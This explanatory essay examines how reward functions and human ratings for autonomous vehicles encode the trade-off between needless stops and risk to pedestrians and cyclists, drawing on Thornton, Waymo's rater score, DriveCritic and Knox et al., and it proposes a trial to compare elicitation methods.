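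In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) simulated the same kind of scene and gave the car 100 points for completing its path. It lost 50 points for failing to yield to a pedestrian and 5 for going faster than 6 metres per second when it couldn't see anyone crossing. The car kept updating the probability that a pedestrian was there and chose its speed to maximise its expected score.

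Anybody can check the trade-off these numbers imply. The penalty is 5 for driving too fast past a blocked view and 50 for failing to yield, so the first counts as much as a 10% chance of the second. A pedestrian who finds that too lenient can say which number should change. Readers can also spot a possible mistake in Thornton's description of the 5-point penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the collision cost, since the largest penalty listed is only ten times as big.

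With these numbers, the car didn't drive as intended. When a pedestrian was hidden behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second, crept up behind the vehicle and couldn't get around it. Thornton judged this too conservative. The problem was partly outside the reward function. At low speed, the steering software planned over a shorter distance and could no longer find a way past. A simpler controller, which slowed down according to how much of the view was blocked, sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

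In *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019) compared Thornton's approach with a controller that switches between four fixed modes, such as yielding and hard braking. Their version of Thornton's reward function adds together terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. Both controllers kept a safe distance from the pedestrian in 750 simulated crossings each. But Thornton's slowed down even when the pedestrian was waiting for the car to pass, because the pedestrian might still have stepped out. Kapania and colleagues count this as a loss of efficiency, though the pedestrian might consider it good driving.

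Engineers chose the terms in both projects. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), draws on virtue ethics to help decide how much weight to give following a path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. That provides a rationale for the weights, but it doesn't show that pedestrians would accept them.

### Who rates the driving in recent systems

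Many newer systems are end-to-end, which means a single network turns camera images directly into a planned trajectory. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers introduced a way to score these trajectories against human judgment. Their dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road.

The rater feedback score is the average score a driving model's plans receive over many scenes. For each scene, trained raters look at a critical moment in a recording and pick three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of which must be good driving. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, such as hesitating. They may take off more when several faults occur together. If the model's plan closely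 matches a rated trajectory, it receives that trajectory's score. The score falls steeply as the plan moves away from the rated trajectories, but never below 4.

Human ratings can shape a car's driving as well as measure it. Poutine was trained with a human-rating score as its reward and reached 7.99. A comparable system, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive and reached 7.56, though the two also differed in their training data. Researchers still used the score in October 2026, when *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) listed published results such as 7.84 and 7.856. The average score doesn't show which kinds of faults separate two systems. A gap of 0.1 could come from braking needlessly in one more scene out of every ten or from committing a safety fault in one more out of every twenty.

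For people outside the car, this score mainly measures whether the car avoids hitting them. The safety criterion covers collisions and near misses, and two of the 11 scene categories are about pedestrians and cyclists, but none of the five criteria measures whether a cyclist would find a pass frightening. The matching rule is also loose by a cyclist's standards. At 40 km/h or more, a plan loses no points at the three-second check if it is within a metre to either side of the rated trajectory, yet a metre can make the difference between a comfortable pass and a frightening one.

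Other systems rely on even fewer people. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two trajectories is better. The paper's main author, a researcher with over five years' experience in the field, labelled all 1,166 test pairs. For the 4,564 training pairs, the researchers either assumed the human driver's trajectory was better or had GPT-5 choose. GPT-5 agreed with the author on 82% of the test pairs of the kind it had labelled for training.

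In some autonomous driving papers, "preference" doesn't refer to anyone's opinion. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) has a preference term in its reward function that software calculates from a plan's distance from a risky trajectory and its closeness to a safe one. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) constructs its preference samples as part of training and balances driving style and safety with four preset weights.

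### Whether judging behaviour avoids the trouble with numbers

Supporters of comparisons say that people can recognise good driving even if they can't put numbers on it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, 2020) notes that people have difficulty assigning values even to behaviour they have been shown. Experts struggle too. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 specialists to set eight weights by hand for a simulated spacecraft landing. Craft trained with one group's weights landed on the pad 20% of the time on average. The figure was 63% for a second group, who also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with another person's comparisons. The groups had only five and six members, but the result suggests that comparisons can at least help people spot badly chosen weights.

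Comparisons also let people consider context. Song and colleagues examined a widely used automatic score that deducts points when a car strays from its lane for more than two seconds, and found that human drivers lost points for moving over to pass a stopped vehicle. In 663 pairs that set lane-keeping against progress, the annotator preferred the human's trajectory 608 times, sometimes because the driver had moved over and sometimes because the driver had stayed in lane. No fixed penalty for leaving the lane could reproduce these preferences.

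Rare harms are much harder to judge from short clips, because a clip shows what happened but not how likely it was. If one car hits a pedestrian once in 10,000 similar scenes and another never does, a rater would have to watch about 10,000 clips to expect to see the difference. Waymo's raters can also see what other road users did next. Braking for a pedestrian who might have stepped out can look needless once the rater knows the pedestrian stayed put.

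The scoring scale limits R as well. Suppose braking scores 10 if a pedestrian steps out and 9 if nobody does, while driving on scores 10 if nobody steps out and the minimum of 4 if the car hits someone. With a probability p that the pedestrian steps out, the two choices have the same expected score when

10p + 9(1 − p) = 4p + 10(1 − p), which gives p = 1/7, or about 14%.

A car trained only to maximise this score would therefore keep driving when the probability of a pedestrian is 10%. That corresponds to an R of 6, far below what most people would probably choose. Real raters may score these cases less consistently, and Waymo published the score as a research benchmark, so its robotaxis may work differently. Even so, the scale limited how many needless stops a life could be worth, although the raters never had to state a number.

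Engineers also make numerical choices after the raters have finished. In a racing game, Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap always won. They trained the software with two loss functions, which are formulas for how badly the weights fit the comparisons. One produced a weight of 0.5 for progress along the track and the other produced 7.0, with all other weights fixed. This fourteenfold difference changed lap times by less than 3%, from about 278 to 271 seconds, but in traffic a similar difference could affect how close a car gets to other people.

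Judging behaviour works best for things a person can see in a few seconds, such as a comfortable gap or a sensible lane change. To set R, people would still need to see how often each outcome happens.

### Whether learned systems hide the trade-off

A cost matrix shows how bad its author considers each mistake, but a learned system may contain nothing a pedestrian could understand. In their review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) report that opacity makes it difficult to determine how values influence many AI systems. Keeping the weights readable can also make predictions less accurate. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added a feature learned by a neural network to a set of hand-written ones. The new reward function predicted people's choices better, but the researchers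 needed further analysis to interpret the new feature.

When a learned system has no readable set of weights, it's hard to tell a moral preference from a technical failure. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained software on the choices of two college recruits, who picked the more ethical of two trajectories in crash dilemmas. The software then chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of test cases, compared with up to 90.3% when it trained without human feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction. But the software trained on the raters' choices never swerved left, which was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios, although it sometimes swerved right. A dislike of swerving wouldn't explain this difference, so a fault in training seems at least as likely.

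However, researchers can recover a trade-off from any reward function that can score whole trips. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, do so by finding the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. If staying parked scores 0, completing a 10-kilometre trip scores 10, and crashing halfway scores −90, then nine completed trips offset one crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres, including the half trip, so this reward function scores driving above staying parked at any crash rate below one per 95 kilometres. The test also works on learned reward functions.

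Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions that researchers had mostly tuned by hand. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven scored a trip that ended in a crash above staying parked. The more cautious of the other two would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk teenage driver has. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, and nobody was about to put them on the road. Still, the researchers had written down the numbers without checking what they implied. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function and the rest of its set-up.

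Learned systems make the trade-off harder to find, but a cost matrix doesn't make it obvious either, as the reversal in Chan and colleagues' survey showed. Even if an end-to-end system has no separate reward function to examine, testers can vary the probability of a pedestrian in a simulator and record when the car starts to brake. That would reveal the system's effective R in those scenes, though perhaps not in others.

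### A trial of both claims

A trial could test both claims using the same simulated car. Researchers would recruit several hundred passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users and randomly split them into two groups. One group would say how many needless stops they would accept to avoid one missed pedestrian, and how much delay they would accept to give a cyclist another metre of space. The other would compare pairs of drives, seen from inside the car and from the street. Engineers would turn each group's answers into a reward function and leave the rest of the software unchanged.

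Each participant would then judge both cars without knowing which was which, first from clips and then from counts of injuries, needless stops and delays over millions of simulated kilometres. The counts are needed because judging clips repeats the task used to build the car based on comparisons, so clips alone would favour that car. If people preferred it in the clips and still preferred it after seeing the counts, asking people to judge behaviour would have avoided the problems of asking them for numbers. If they changed their minds after seeing the counts, the method would have failed to capture their preferences about rare harms.

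To test whether learning hides the trade-off, the researchers would give outside inspectors either a cost matrix or a learned reward function, with equal time and access to the simulator. Some copies would contain a deliberate fault, such as a penalty for passing close to a cyclist set at half its intended value. The inspectors would look for faults and predict how many needless stops the car would make for each pedestrian it missed. If those with the learned version did clearly worse, regulators would have good reason to require an explicit statement of the trade-off. If both groups did badly, publishing the numbers wouldn't be enough, and regulators would have to test the driving itself.
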